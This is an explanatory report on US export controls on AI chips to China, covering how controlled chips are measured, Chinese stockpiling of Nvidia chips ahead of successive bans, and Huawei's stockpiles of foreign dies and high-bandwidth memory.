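# Stockpiled and Older AI Chips Under Export Controls, and How They Change the Lag Between Rivals

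## Chip export controls and how computing power is counted

Export controls require a seller to get a government licence before sending certain goods abroad. Since October 2022 the United States has applied them to the chips used to build and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems, with China as the main target. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the controls. For most of that time it has reviewed applications to send the strongest chips to China under a "presumption of denial", which effectively bans those exports.

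Export controls restrict new shipments, so a country keeps the chips it already owns and can still buy chips too old or too weak to fall under the rules. China has used both stockpiled and exempt chips, in addition to smuggling chips and renting them overseas. Estimates of how much computing power (compute, for short) each of these two sources has provided, and how far it has narrowed the gap between Chinese and American AI developers, depend a good deal on how compute is counted.

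### Why governments control chips

AI models improve through better algorithms, larger datasets and more compute. Compute depends on chips, which are easier to stop at a border than algorithms and data because they are physical objects rather than files. ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) describes products that contain billions of transistors, require a scarce, specialized type of memory, and can be manufactured by only a few companies. Many of the factories are outside the United States, but under "foreign direct product" rules, Washington claims authority over certain goods that foreign factories make with American technology, software or tools.

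The official case for the controls is mainly military. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), the first of the chip rules, cited the use of chips to design nuclear weapons and missiles, speed up military decisions, and surveil Chinese citizens. The bureau's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) put more weight on AI itself, on the ground that models trained on advanced chips could help design and use such weapons.

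The usual AI chip is a graphics processing unit (GPU), originally designed for computer graphics and games. Nvidia, a Californian company, dominates the market. Most of the work in AI is multiplying large grids of numbers, and a GPU splits that work among many small cores that run at the same time (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026, *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*). The cores sit on a die, a single piece of silicon. Beside the die, the manufacturer packages stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which hold the model's numbers and feed them to the cores. The chip's memory bandwidth is how fast the memory can do this. Large models need many chips working together, so separate links carry data between chips.

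Developers use these chips to train AI models and to run them. Training adjusts a model's internal numbers using a vast number of examples, and it depends mostly on arithmetic speed and fast links between chips. Running the finished model, for customers or for the developer's own research, is called inference and is often limited by memory bandwidth. A chip that is poor for one use can therefore be quite good for the other, and Chinese buyers have benefited from this.

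### Stock and flow

A country's stock of compute is all the computing power it holds on a given day, and its flow is the amount it adds in a year. Export controls reduce the flow but, with few exceptions, don't affect the stock a country already has.

A hypothetical example shows why this matters. Suppose one country holds 1,000 chips and adds 500 a year, while its rival holds 2,000 and adds 1,000. The rival's advantage stays at two to one. If a ban then cuts the first country's additions to 100 a year, the advantage doesn't change immediately, but after a year the totals are 1,100 and 3,000, or 2.7 to one, and after three years the advantage is 3.8 to one. So the ban works, but slowly. If the first country had bought an extra 500 chips just before the ban, the advantage would have taken about three years, rather than one, to reach 2.7 to one.

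The example treats all chips as equal, which makes the hoarder's position look stronger than it would be. Real chips wear out, and the chips the rival buys in the third year are better than any in the hoard.

American policy has recently begun to cover how chips are used after they are sold. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) describes limits on remote access as a move from blocking individual shipments to managing how compute is accumulated and used over time. The November 2026 rule on rented compute is a partial step in that direction, since it also applies to data centres that were already serving Chinese companies (*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, 2026). However, American officials cannot recall chips that are already in China.

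### How the rules measure a chip

To control "advanced" chips, regulators need a number that separates them from the rest. The October 2022 rule used two numbers together. A chip fell under the new control only if its links could move 600 gigabytes or more per second to and from other chips, and its processing score also reached 4,800. The 2023 rule gave the score its present name, total processing performance (TPP), and a cleaner formula:

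TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions per second. Each step multiplies two numbers and adds a third, which the industry counts as two operations, hence the factor of 2. Datasheets usually give the doubled figure, so the score is usually the advertised trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. If a chip has several processing units, their scores are added together.

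The calculation includes bit length because chips process shorter numbers faster. A chip that performs 300 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers will typically perform 600 trillion on 8-bit numbers, and multiplying the trillions of operations by the bit length gives 4,800 in both cases. If the results differ, the highest one counts. The calculation excludes the extra speed that some chips gain by skipping zeros.

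Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, has an advertised peak of, for example, 312 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, or 156 trillion multiply-accumulate steps. Its TPP is therefore 2 × 156 × 16 = 4,992, just over the threshold. Its links run at 600 gigabytes per second, exactly at the threshold. The A100 met both thresholds, so it needed a licence.

But the rule covered only chips that met both conditions, so a manufacturer could avoid it by failing one. Nvidia made the A800 and H800, versions of the A100 and its successor, the H100, with slower links between chips but almost the same computing speed. Chinese customers could legally buy these versions for about a year. In 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security conceded that chips outside its first rule could provide "nearly comparable" capability for training AI models.

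The October 2023 rule closed this gap by dropping the link test. Any data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more now needed a licence, however slow its links. That alone would have invited a different trick, which was to sell twice as many chips of half the size. The agency's answer was performance density, a chip's TPP divided by the area of its logic dies in square millimetres. (Only dies with modern, non-planar transistors count towards the area.)

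The A100's die measures 826 square millimetres, which gives it a density of about 6.0. If the design were cut in half, each piece would have a TPP of 2,496, far below 4,800, but its density would still be about 6.0. The 2023 rule puts a data-centre chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92 in the same category as the most powerful chips, so both halves would need a licence. A designer can lower the density only by spreading the same performance over more silicon, which costs money.

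Below that tier, the rule created another for mid-range data-centre chips. It covers chips with a density below 5.92 that have either a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. Exporters could ship these chips to China after notifying the government, unless officials objected within 25 days. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, fell just outside this tier. Its advertised 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second give it a TPP of 2,368, and its die of 814 square millimetres gives it a density of 2.9.

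### The rules in order

The H20 was weak at arithmetic but had strong memory performance, and later rules gave more weight to memory. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) restricted certain HBM sold as a separate component, because advanced AI models need its capacity and bandwidth. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that the H20 required a licence. According to a securities filing by Nvidia, the requirement covered any chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, its link bandwidth or a combination of the two, regardless of the chip's TPP. Nvidia (2025) took a charge of $4.5 billion for excess H20 stock and purchase commitments.

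The government then reversed itself on the H20 within months, and later loosened its policy for the H200, a much stronger chip. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) sets ceilings on both memory bandwidth and TPP.

| Date | Measure | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 7 October 2022 (chip controls in force 21 October) | Licence for chips with both a processing score of 4,800 and links of 600 GB/s | Bureau of Industry and Security |
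| 17 October 2023 (in force 17 November) | Link test dropped, performance density added | Bureau of Industry and Security |
| 2 December 2024 (compliance on memory from 31 December) | Licence for certain high-bandwidth memory | Bureau of Industry and Security |
| 9 April 2025 | Licence for the H20 and chips with similar bandwidth | Nvidia |
| July–August 2025 | Reversal: government promises H20 licences, then begins to grant them | Nvidia's public statements |
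| 15 January 2026 | Case-by-case review for the H200 and similar chips | Bureau of Industry and Security |
| 19 November 2026 | Licence for chips in data centres that give Chinese companies large-scale remote access | Morrison Foerster |

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for AI chips. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and the November 2026 measure formally removed most of it.

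### H100-equivalents

TPP is used to sort individual chips, but analysts adding up a country's whole stock prefer a unit that is easier to picture, the H100-equivalent (H100e). *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an estimate from the China and technology newsletter ChinaTalk, follows the research group Epoch AI's definition, which divides a chip's peak 8-bit operations per second by the 1,979 trillion of Nvidia's H100. An A100, at 624 trillion, is therefore worth 0.32 H100e, an H20 about 0.15, and Nvidia's newer B200 roughly 2.5. A million H20s would come to about 150,000 H100e.

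The H100e is a convenient but crude unit. Like TPP, it is based on peak arithmetic speed, so it doesn't account for memory speed. That matters because a chip has to read the model's numbers out of memory to produce each token (a word or part of a word). The H20's memory delivers about 4,000 gigabytes per second, enough to read a 70-gigabyte model 57 times, so a single user could get at most about 57 tokens per second. The H100's memory delivers about 3,350 gigabytes per second, which allows 48. The H20 is therefore faster at this task, even though it counts as only 0.15 H100e. Arithmetic speed matters more when a chip serves many users at once, because one reading of the model then serves all of them. Still, ChinaTalk considers the H20 arguably the more powerful of the two for inference.

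The count also excludes the speed of the links between chips. An H800 scores 1 H100e, although Nvidia had slowed its links to satisfy the 2022 rule, and slow links reduce performance most when thousands of chips train one model together. Software is excluded too. The Ascend 910C, from the Chinese company Huawei, is worth about 0.77 H100e on paper, but ChinaTalk treats how well Huawei's chips and their software perform in practice as an open question.

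The distortion probably grows with each generation. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the 16-bit arithmetic speed of Nvidia's data-centre chips doubled every 1.43 years, while memory size and bandwidth took 3.29 to 3.41 years to double. Arithmetic speed therefore grows about fivefold each time bandwidth doubles. As a result, a newer chip's H100e score tends to overstate its advantage on work limited by memory, and an old chip's score may understate its usefulness for inference. H100e is a serviceable rough guide to training capacity, but it measures peak performance, which real systems do not sustain.

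### Two routes around a ban, and what "lag" means

Stockpiling means buying more chips, or parts to make them, than are immediately needed before an expected restriction. American officials worried about it from the start. When companies asked for longer notice of new rules, the Bureau of Industry and Security replied that a six-month delay in 2022 would have given Chinese buyers time to acquire key manufacturing equipment and stockpile parts for future supercomputers.

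Lagging hardware means chips on legal sale that are older, or deliberately weaker, than the best on the market. The H20 was one example, and the H200 is another, far better one. Tang and Tran place the H200 below Nvidia's most advanced Blackwell generation but judge it well suited to large-scale training and inference. The size of the lag depends on which chips regulators restrict. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that the recent loosening of US policy could shrink the performance gap between controlled and uncontrolled chips from a factor of 23.6 to 3.54.

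A stockpile is a single large addition to a country's stock of computing power, while lagging hardware is a flow that continues for as long as the rules permit it. China has used both.

Lag here means the time between one AI programme reaching a given level of capability and its rival reaching the same level. If an American model first passes a test in March and a Chinese model first passes it in November, the lag on that test is eight months. About seven H20s equal one H100 in peak arithmetic speed, so a developer with enough money, electricity and engineering skill can partly make up for weaker chips by using more of them. A programme running on two-year-old chips can therefore trail its rival by much less than two years, or by more than two years if it has too few chips.

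## Buying chips before a ban takes effect

The simplest way to build a stockpile is to buy chips while it is still legal. A buying window opens when buyers first see signs of a coming restriction and closes when shipments stop. Chinese technology companies rushed to buy in two windows, which closed in October 2023 and April 2025. They tried again with the H200 around the start of 2026, but their own government asked some of them to stop.

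### How a window opens and closes

Buyers can learn of a coming ban from a published rule with a later start date, but often they rely on press reports or past experience. After Washington banned the A100 in 2022, Chinese buyers had good reason to think its replacements would be next. According to Nikkei Asia's *ByteDance, Alibaba, and Tencent stockpile billions worth of Nvidia chips*, the three companies began preparing in 2024 for a ban on the H20, which came in April 2025. Press reports can also be wrong. On the day the government told Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence, the American broadcaster NPR reported that the Trump administration had backed off restricting the chip, in a story cited by the think tank IFP (the Institute for Progress).

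Before a ban takes effect, buyers order more chips and ask for them sooner. They can do this without committing much money if the seller accepts a deposit instead of full payment, as Nvidia used to do for Chinese customers. Total orders therefore tend to be much larger than deliveries.

How many chips arrive before a ban depends on the supplier. Nvidia designs its chips, but the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them, and raising output takes months. Invezz's *Nvidia’s China tightrope* (January 2026) reports that Nvidia asked TSMC for more H200s, with the extra capacity due in the second quarter of that year. If a ban is only a few weeks away, Nvidia can ship only what it already has in stock or in production, unless it diverts chips from other customers.

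A published rule usually takes effect some weeks after its announcement, which gives buyers time to stock up on chips. The US government can also stop shipments at once by sending an "is informed" letter to a single company. In August 2022, October 2023 and April 2025, officials told Nvidia directly that a restriction applied immediately.

When a ban takes effect, the supplier is left with any chips it has not shipped. This hardly matters if other customers want them. In its *Form 8-K* (2023), a notice to investors, Nvidia expected no meaningful near-term loss from that year's ban because worldwide demand was so strong. But Nvidia had designed the H20 for China and had no market for it elsewhere, so the 2025 ban left the company with billions of dollars of unsaleable stock. It first expected a charge of up to $5.5 billion, but reusing some materials reduced that by about $1 billion.

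### What China bought while sales were legal

ChinaTalk published its estimates of these purchases in April 2026, using data from Epoch AI.

| Chip | On sale to China | Units | H100e | Notice before the cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 2020 to August 2022 | 198,000 | 62,000 | None |
| A800 | October 2022 to October 2023 | 121,000 | 38,000 | 6 days |
| H800 | Early 2023 to October 2023 | 116,000 | 116,000 | 6 days |
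| H20 | February 2024 to April 2025 | 1,495,000 | 224,000 | None |

The figures cover everything Chinese customers bought while each chip was on sale, so they include ordinary purchases as well as hoarding. The H20 makes up 77% of the units and about half of the computing power, while the H800 makes up 6% of the units and 26% of the power. AMD chips add another 22,000 H100e. ChinaTalk estimates all legal purchases at a little over 460,000 H100e, with a 90% range of 395,000 to 570,000.

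Nobody publishes a count of these chips, so Epoch AI estimates how much of Nvidia's revenue came from each model and divides that by an average price (*Methodology*). For the H20, it assumes a price of $10,000 to $15,000 in 2024 and slightly less in 2025. The A100 estimate is the least certain because Nvidia sold the same chip worldwide, which makes China's share hard to isolate. Epoch AI's Nvidia data also begin only in 2022, so the estimate may miss A100s that Chinese companies bought in the chip's first two years.

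At least one other count is higher. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60 percent* puts AMD at 160,000 cards, or 4% of the Chinese market. That implies a total of about 4 million cards, with roughly 2 million from Nvidia, which is about twice Epoch AI's highest estimate for any year. The larger figure may include cheaper cards that Epoch AI leaves out, but the gap is big enough that the unit counts in the table deserve some caution.

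Chinese companies had little chance to rush to buy A100s. The licence requirement took effect on 26 August 2022, the day Nvidia learned of it and six weeks before the October rule, according to WorldECR's *New licence requirement may force NVIDIA to ‘transition’ operations out of China* (2022). The government let Nvidia keep filling orders from its Hong Kong facility for another year, but only for customers outside China, according to TechTarget. Nvidia could have lost $400 million, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Export Rules May Cost Nvidia $400 Million, Prevent Completion of H100*, enough to buy about 33,000 A100s at $12,000 each. In October, Nvidia shipped the first A800s, which Chinese companies could buy as a substitute.

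### October 2023: six days instead of thirty

By the summer of 2023, Chinese companies expected the United States to restrict the A800 and H800 too. Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba were rushing to buy Nvidia chips "amid concern" about a new American clampdown, according to the Financial Times' *China’s internet giants order $5bn of Nvidia chips to power AI ambitions* (2023). A summary of that story, The Sun's *China internet giants order US$5b of Nvidia chips to power AI goals*, divides the $5 billion into $1 billion for about 100,000 A800s due in 2023 and $4 billion for chips due in 2024.

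It is hard to tell how much of this buying was hoarding. Nvidia said that internet companies often order data-centre equipment many months in advance (Qian 2023, *Web Giants Spend Big Each Year, Nvidia Says After Report Chinese Firms*). The companies were also racing to build generative AI and would have wanted more chips that year even without a ban.

Deliveries to China show little sign of a rush to buy chips before the ban. Epoch AI estimates that China received between 26,000 and 29,000 A800s in every quarter from late 2022 to September 2023. H800 deliveries rose from 32,000 in the second quarter of 2023 to 57,000 in the third, but H100 deliveries to the rest of the world grew at almost the same rate, most likely because Nvidia was making more of both. However, Epoch AI's method could hide a short spike because it divides quarterly revenue using approximate shares.

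The US government announced the new rule on 17 October 2023, with 30 days before it took effect. Nvidia had already filled its Chinese orders for 2023 and tried to deliver some of the 2024 orders early, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Lim (2023) summarizes in *Nvidia wobbles on fear U.S. export rules could force it to cancel*. But on Monday 23 October, less than a week after the announcement, officials told the company that the rule was "effective immediately", according to Fox Business' *Nvidia says US sped up export curbs on AI chips*.

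Orders worth more than $5 billion were now in doubt. The Journal's figure covered only chips due in 2024, unlike the similar Financial Times figure from August. At about $30,000 each, $5 billion would have bought 167,000 H800s, more than China received in all the time the chip was on sale. If the orders were all for A800s, they would have equaled about 130,000 H100e. Either way, the undelivered orders were about as large as all the A800s and H800s China had received.

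### April 2025: the million H20s

The H20 went on sale in February 2024, and by early 2025 its buyers were preparing for the next ban. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent asked Nvidia to deliver about one million H20s, roughly a full year's supply, ideally by the end of May. One of Nikkei Asia's sources said these rush orders were worth more than $12 billion. IFP estimated orders of 1.3 million chips, based on a separate news report of at least $16 billion in orders and a price of $12,000 a chip.

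The companies also had immediate uses for the chips. Demand for computing power in China jumped after the AI company DeepSeek drew worldwide attention in January 2025, and in February Tencent began adding DeepSeek's models to its WeChat app. H3C, a large Chinese server maker, warned that it might run out of H20s, with new shipments not expected until mid-April (Nover, in *Nvidia delays could slow down China at a crucial time*).

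The ban came on 9 April. Five days later, officials told Nvidia that it would last indefinitely, according to Nvidia's *Form 8-K* (2025). Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, told investors in the *Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2025) that there had been no grace period for selling the chips already in stock.

Nvidia's accounts show that it sold $4.6 billion of H20s between 27 January, when its financial quarter began, and 9 April. That is about 400,000 chips at Epoch AI's average 2025 price of $11,400. Nvidia could not ship another $2.5 billion of H20s that quarter and expected to lose about $8 billion of sales in the next. These amounts total $15.1 billion, close to the $16 billion of reported orders, and Nvidia had delivered only about 30% of that total. The comparison is inexact because Nvidia's figures cover all its H20 customers.

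The three companies requested a million chips, while ChinaTalk's estimate of 1.5 million counts H20s delivered to all Chinese buyers since February 2024. Epoch AI's quarterly figures put about 963,000 of those deliveries in 2024, before most of the rush, and 533,000 in 2025. These dates are approximate because Epoch AI converts Nvidia's financial quarters to calendar ones. Analysts also estimated that Nvidia shipped about one million H20s in 2024. So at most around half of the requested million can have arrived, and probably less, because other companies were buying too.

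A rough calculation suggests that the rush brought China nearly 150,000 extra H20s, equivalent to a little over 20,000 H100e. Nvidia shipped about 3,500 H20s a day in the last quarter of 2024. At that pace it would have delivered 255,000 in the 72 days before the ban, but it delivered about 400,000. The estimate could be too high, because some of the increase surely came from the DeepSeek boom, or too low, because the baseline may already include some early hoarding. The extra computing power is small compared with Nvidia's worldwide B200 shipments, which came to 1.3 million H100e in the first quarter of 2025 alone.

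### What the H800s made possible

A modest number of good chips can matter more than you would expect from the totals, and DeepSeek-V3 is the best-known example. DeepSeek released the model in December 2024, more than a year after H800 sales had ended. In its technical report, which IFP cites, the company said it trained the model in less than two months on 2,048 H800s. Even with every chip running around the clock, that is under about 3 million GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip working for one hour).

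The cluster was less than 2% of the H800s that China had bought. In theory, the full stock could have supported more than 50 such training runs at once, but the chips belonged to many companies and were also needed to serve customers. The GPU-hour figure leaves out earlier experiments and failed attempts, so it understates the computing a developer needs to produce a model like V3.

The H20 would have been a poor replacement for this job. IFP calculates that training Tencent's Hunyuan-Large, a model of about the same size, on 2,700 H20s would take four to nine months.

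IFP blames slow regulation for DeepSeek's success. H800s could be legally sold to China for nearly seven months before the government blocked them, although IFP thinks DeepSeek's cluster probably broke a separate American rule against supplying chips for supercomputers in China. Supporters of the controls argue that Chinese developers would have moved faster with full access to American chips. DeepSeek's chief executive has given this view some support by saying that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, never money.

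Eugene Lee, an AI engineer in Hong Kong, told Nikkei Asia in 2025 that many large Chinese models still depended on H100s and H800s bought earlier. He thought training of advanced models could suffer badly if those chips ran out. H800s bought in the summer of 2023 were thus still important almost two years later.

### Buy now or wait

Even so, chips improve quickly, and money spent on this year's model can't be spent on next year's. A buyer considering buying early has to weigh that improvement against the chance that next year's model will be banned.

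Let the computing power that a dollar buys today be 1. Suppose waiting a year raises it by a fraction g, but there is a probability p that a ban arrives first and leaves the buyer with a fallback, such as a domestic chip, that delivers f per dollar. If having the chip a year earlier is worth u, waiting pays when:

(1 − p)(1 + g) + pf > 1 + u

Suppose a buyer expects a 40% improvement (g = 0.4), has a fallback half as good as today's chip (f = 0.5) and values the extra year at 0.2. With no risk of a ban, waiting is worth 1.4 and buying now is worth 1.2, so the buyer should wait. The two options are equal when the probability of a ban (p) is about 22%, and above that it is better to buy now.

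Chinese buyers in 2023 faced a much easier decision, because the next legal chip would be worse for training. An H800 cost about $30,000 and supplied 1 H100e. The H20 that followed cost about $12,000 and supplied 0.15 H100e, or $80,000 per H100e. A company that passed up H800s in September 2023 and bought H20s the next spring paid more than two and a half times as much for the same peak arithmetic, although it got a very good inference chip. One Chinese executive told Nikkei Asia that the H20's "strong performance" was a reason to buy it.

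Waiting looked like the better choice after December 2025, when President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China. The H200 cost about $27,000 and, like the H800, counts as 1 H100e. Companies that had filled their data centres with H20s at the start of 2025 had paid roughly three times as much per unit of arithmetic. They couldn't have known the rules would loosen, and they did already have their chips.

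Chinese companies ordered more than 2 million H200s, while Nvidia had about 700,000 in stock. If fully delivered, the orders would have cost around $54 billion and supplied more than four times as much computing power as all of China's earlier legal purchases. In January 2026, Chinese authorities asked some technology companies to stop placing new orders. Officials were still deciding whether to allow the chips in and on what terms, and did not want companies to stockpile them first, according to a report in The Information summarized by Invezz.

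Buying H200s early can make sense for a Chinese technology company but conflict with Beijing's aim of reducing dependence on American suppliers. Every large order also takes business away from domestic chipmakers such as Huawei. If companies had stockpiled the chips in January, any conditions officials set later would have had little effect. Bloomberg reported during the pause that Beijing was preparing to allow some commercial purchases while excluding the military, state-owned enterprises and critical infrastructure.

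After its experience with the H20, Nvidia also wanted full payment when a customer ordered, with no refunds or cancellations, so a sudden ban would cost the buyer instead of Nvidia. In a few cases it would accept insurance or collateral in place of cash. These terms make speculative orders much more expensive and probably make order totals a better guide to what buyers want. In April 2026, ChinaTalk still considered the H200 orders unconfirmed and left them out of its count.

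### Does notice or supply matter more?

American officials have long argued that advance notice encourages stockpiling, and they refused a six-month delay in 2022 for that reason. The events of October 2023 support their argument, since Nvidia tried to move the next year's deliveries ahead of the deadline as soon as it had a date. It is less clear whether the government shortened the notice period because of this. Reuters (2023) found no explanation in Nvidia's filing, and the Commerce Department declined to comment.

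Buyers don't need official notice to prepare for a ban, however. They received none before the H20 ban in 2025, but had been preparing since 2024. An executive at a company that supplies ByteDance and Alibaba described its clients as "very calm" after the ban because they had seen it coming. Removing the notice period gives buyers less time to buy chips, but it can't stop them from buying early when they expect a ban.

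The competing view is that chip supply limits how much China can stockpile. IFP argues that Nvidia can sell every chip it can make, and that making H20s uses manufacturing capacity that could have made better chips for American buyers. If so, a few more weeks of notice should make little difference to how much China receives.

For 2023 that seems right. The early cut-off removed 25 days from the notice period. In the previous quarter, China received A800s and H800s totalling about 715 H100e a day. At that rate, it would have received about 18,000 H100e in the lost days, little more than a tenth of the outstanding orders. Nvidia could have sent more by diverting chips from other customers, but those customers were short of chips too.

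In 2025 the cut-off date mattered far more. If the government had given 30 days' notice from 9 April, Nvidia could have shipped the $2.5 billion of H20s it had planned to deliver by 27 April, plus about $1 billion more at the pace it expected for the following quarter. That would have been about 310,000 chips, or 47,000 H100e, around twice what the rush seems to have added before the ban.

The difference is probably how long Nvidia had to prepare. In 2023 its newest chips were scarce everywhere, and the rush for early delivery lasted only days. By April 2025 the company had spent months stockpiling a chip it could sell only in China, and a large batch was nearly ready. Supply is the tighter limit when a rush is short, but a longer rush gives the supplier time to produce more chips, and then buyers can get a great many even with only a few weeks of notice.

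## Stockpiling chip dies, memory and manufacturing equipment

Chinese companies have also stockpiled what they need to make AI chips at home. Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, relied heavily on Taiwanese dies and South Korean memory in 2024 and 2025. Huawei and other Chinese firms bought large amounts of foreign manufacturing equipment before new restrictions arrived.

### Why parts can matter more than finished chips

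An imported H20 adds its own computing power and nothing more. An imported stack of memory can let a factory finish a chip whose other parts China already makes, so a stock of parts keeps domestic production going after imports stop. It also gives Chinese suppliers time to learn to make whatever is missing. But parts are useful only in the right proportions:

finished chips = the smaller of (dies ÷ dies per chip) and (memory stacks ÷ stacks per chip)

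The Ascend 910C, Huawei's best chip of 2025, has two large logic dies, which do the arithmetic, and 128 gigabytes of HBM, according to a 2026 Epoch AI study of Huawei's roadmap. The stockpiled HBM came in 16-gigabyte stacks, so each chip needs eight. The stock estimates below come from *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), published by the research firm SemiAnalysis.

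| Part | Stock | Needed per 910C | Chips possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dies from TSMC | 2.9 million | 2 | 1.45 million |
| HBM stacks | 13 million | 8 | 1.63 million |

Memory probably limited Huawei's production more than dies did, although dies would have run out first if Huawei had received all of these parts and no others. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei received only 80% of the HBM, enough for 1.3 million chips, and Huawei could also get dies from a Chinese manufacturer. If a fifth of those chips fail during packaging, as the study also assumes, about 1.04 million remain. Making the older 910B instead wouldn't change which part runs out first, because it uses half the memory and one die instead of two.

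At 0.77 H100e each, those 910Cs come to about 800,000 H100e, compared with a little over 460,000 for all the finished chips that China bought legally up to April 2025. McGuire reports in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that DeepSeek's researchers found a 910C performs about 60% as well as an H100. That would reduce the total to roughly 620,000, so the parts would still have provided more computing power than the finished chips.

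### The dies from TSMC

American controls had cut Huawei off from TSMC, so Huawei used front companies. TSMC officially made the dies for Sophgo, a Chinese firm, but reverse engineering showed that they matched those in Huawei's Ascend 910B. TSMC stopped shipments to Sophgo, reported the matter to the authorities and maintained that it had followed all the rules. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) reports that TSMC was under investigation in July 2025 and faced a possible fine of more than $1 billion. The paper puts the number of dies at over 2 million, lower than the SemiAnalysis figure.

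The dies were cheap. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei spent roughly $500 million on TSMC wafers through Sophgo in 2024. If that paid for all 2.9 million dies, each cost about $170, and the pair in a 910C cost under $350. The chip's memory would cost about $1,900 at $15 a gigabyte, the price the study assumes for smuggled HBM.

In September 2025, Patel and colleagues forecast that the TSMC dies would run out within nine months, by about June 2026. Their production figures make that plausible. They estimate that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024, mostly 910Bs, and would ship 805,000 in 2025, including 653,000 910Cs. If all the other chips were 910Bs, the two years' shipments contained about 2 million dies, and making them used about 2.5 million, including those lost to packaging failures. That would leave around 400,000 TSMC dies at the start of 2026, about three months' supply at the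 2025 rate. The TSMC dies would last longer if Huawei had already used some Chinese dies.

Epoch AI likewise expects Huawei to use up its stockpiled parts in 2026. Huawei has moved to a new chip, the Ascend 950, which depends much more on SMIC, China's leading foundry (a company that makes chips to other firms' designs). The 950's two dies are about 400 square millimetres each, compared with about 665 for each of the 910C's.

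Smaller dies suit a less reliable factory. Defects fall across a silicon wafer more or less at random, so a large die is more likely to contain one. The share of good dies, called the yield, falls exponentially with area:

yield = e^(−defects per square millimetre × die area)

In Epoch AI's example, a 137-square-millimetre phone chip has a yield of 70%. At the same defect rate, an 800-square-millimetre die would have a yield of 12%. The same formula gives about 18% for the 910C's dies and 35% for the 950's, which are smaller. More of the 950's dies also fit on a wafer, so SMIC would get over three times as many working dies from each one. The 950 chip is weaker than the 910C, at about 0.5 H100e, but a wafer of 950 dies would still provide roughly twice as much computing power as one used for the 910C.

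The American government has also made it harder to repeat the Sophgo purchases. It presumes that an advanced logic chip from an unapproved designer is a restricted data-centre chip unless the manufacturer can show otherwise. According to Morrison Foerster, the November 2026 rule narrows the ways foundries and packaging companies can do so. Front companies may still have been getting TSMC to make other Huawei parts in 2025. Patel and colleagues believed these included network switches and data-centre processors, which would free SMIC's factories to make more Ascend dies.

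### How memory became the bottleneck

The December 2024 rule on HBM required full compliance 29 days after its announcement. Patel and colleagues estimate that Samsung sent China 7 million stacks in that time, out of 11.4 million it supplied directly. Samsung had plenty to sell because it had failed to enter the supply chain for Western AI chips. Officials and the press had also given Chinese buyers months of warning.

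Seven million HBM stacks is enough for 700,000 910Cs after packaging losses, or about 540,000 H100e. By comparison, 30 days' notice of the H20 ban would have let through about 47,000 H100e. The memory was useful only with matching dies, and the monthly figure comes from a single research firm. But if that figure is even roughly right, the notice period for HBM did far more harm to American policy than any notice period for finished chips.

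Patel and colleagues expected China to run out of foreign HBM by the end of 2025 and then depend on CXMT, its main maker of ordinary computer memory, which was only starting to produce HBM. They forecast that CXMT would make about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. With enough memory for all its dies, Huawei could have made over 5 million. China's requests in trade talks also suggest that memory was the bottleneck. It asked Washington to relax the HBM controls but did not ask for more access to TSMC or better lithography tools, the machines that print circuits onto silicon.

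The stock lasted somewhat longer than that. Epoch AI starts with Huawei's 10.4 million HBM stacks and subtracts about 7.6 million that were used in chips made in late 2024 and 2025 or wasted in packaging. The remaining 2.8 million would be enough for 280,000 910Cs in 2026. Epoch AI adds another 150,000 on the assumption that smuggled HBM met part of Huawei's needs in 2025, which preserved some of the stock.

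That addition is speculative. Analysts allege that two Samsung distributors, CoAsia and Faraday, sold restricted HBM to China, and Epoch AI attributes unusual jumps in their monthly revenue to smuggling. Patel and colleagues reported that the memory was shipped attached to non-functional chips, and thought this particular scheme had stopped after they exposed it.

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026. The table shows its estimate of where the chips' memory comes from, with approximate computing power calculated from each chip's peak speed.

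| Chip | Units | Source of memory | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Lower-bandwidth memory that CXMT could supply | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM stockpiled by 2024 or spared by smuggling | 330,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM | 40,000 |

Patel and colleagues were about right on how many chips Chinese HBM could support, but they expected Huawei's total output to fall, and it rose. The biggest reason is the 950PR, which probably doesn't use HBM. Huawei designed it for prefill, the stage of inference that processes the user's prompt. Prefill needs a lot of arithmetic for each byte of memory traffic, so slower memory matters less. Decoding, the stage that generates the answer, depends more on memory bandwidth, so Huawei reserves its scarce HBM for chips that do decoding.

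The 950PR's bandwidth is 1.6 terabytes per second, half that of the 910C, so Huawei has avoided the shortage for only some workloads. The old stock still matters because the 910Cs provide more than a third of the estimated computing power for 2026.

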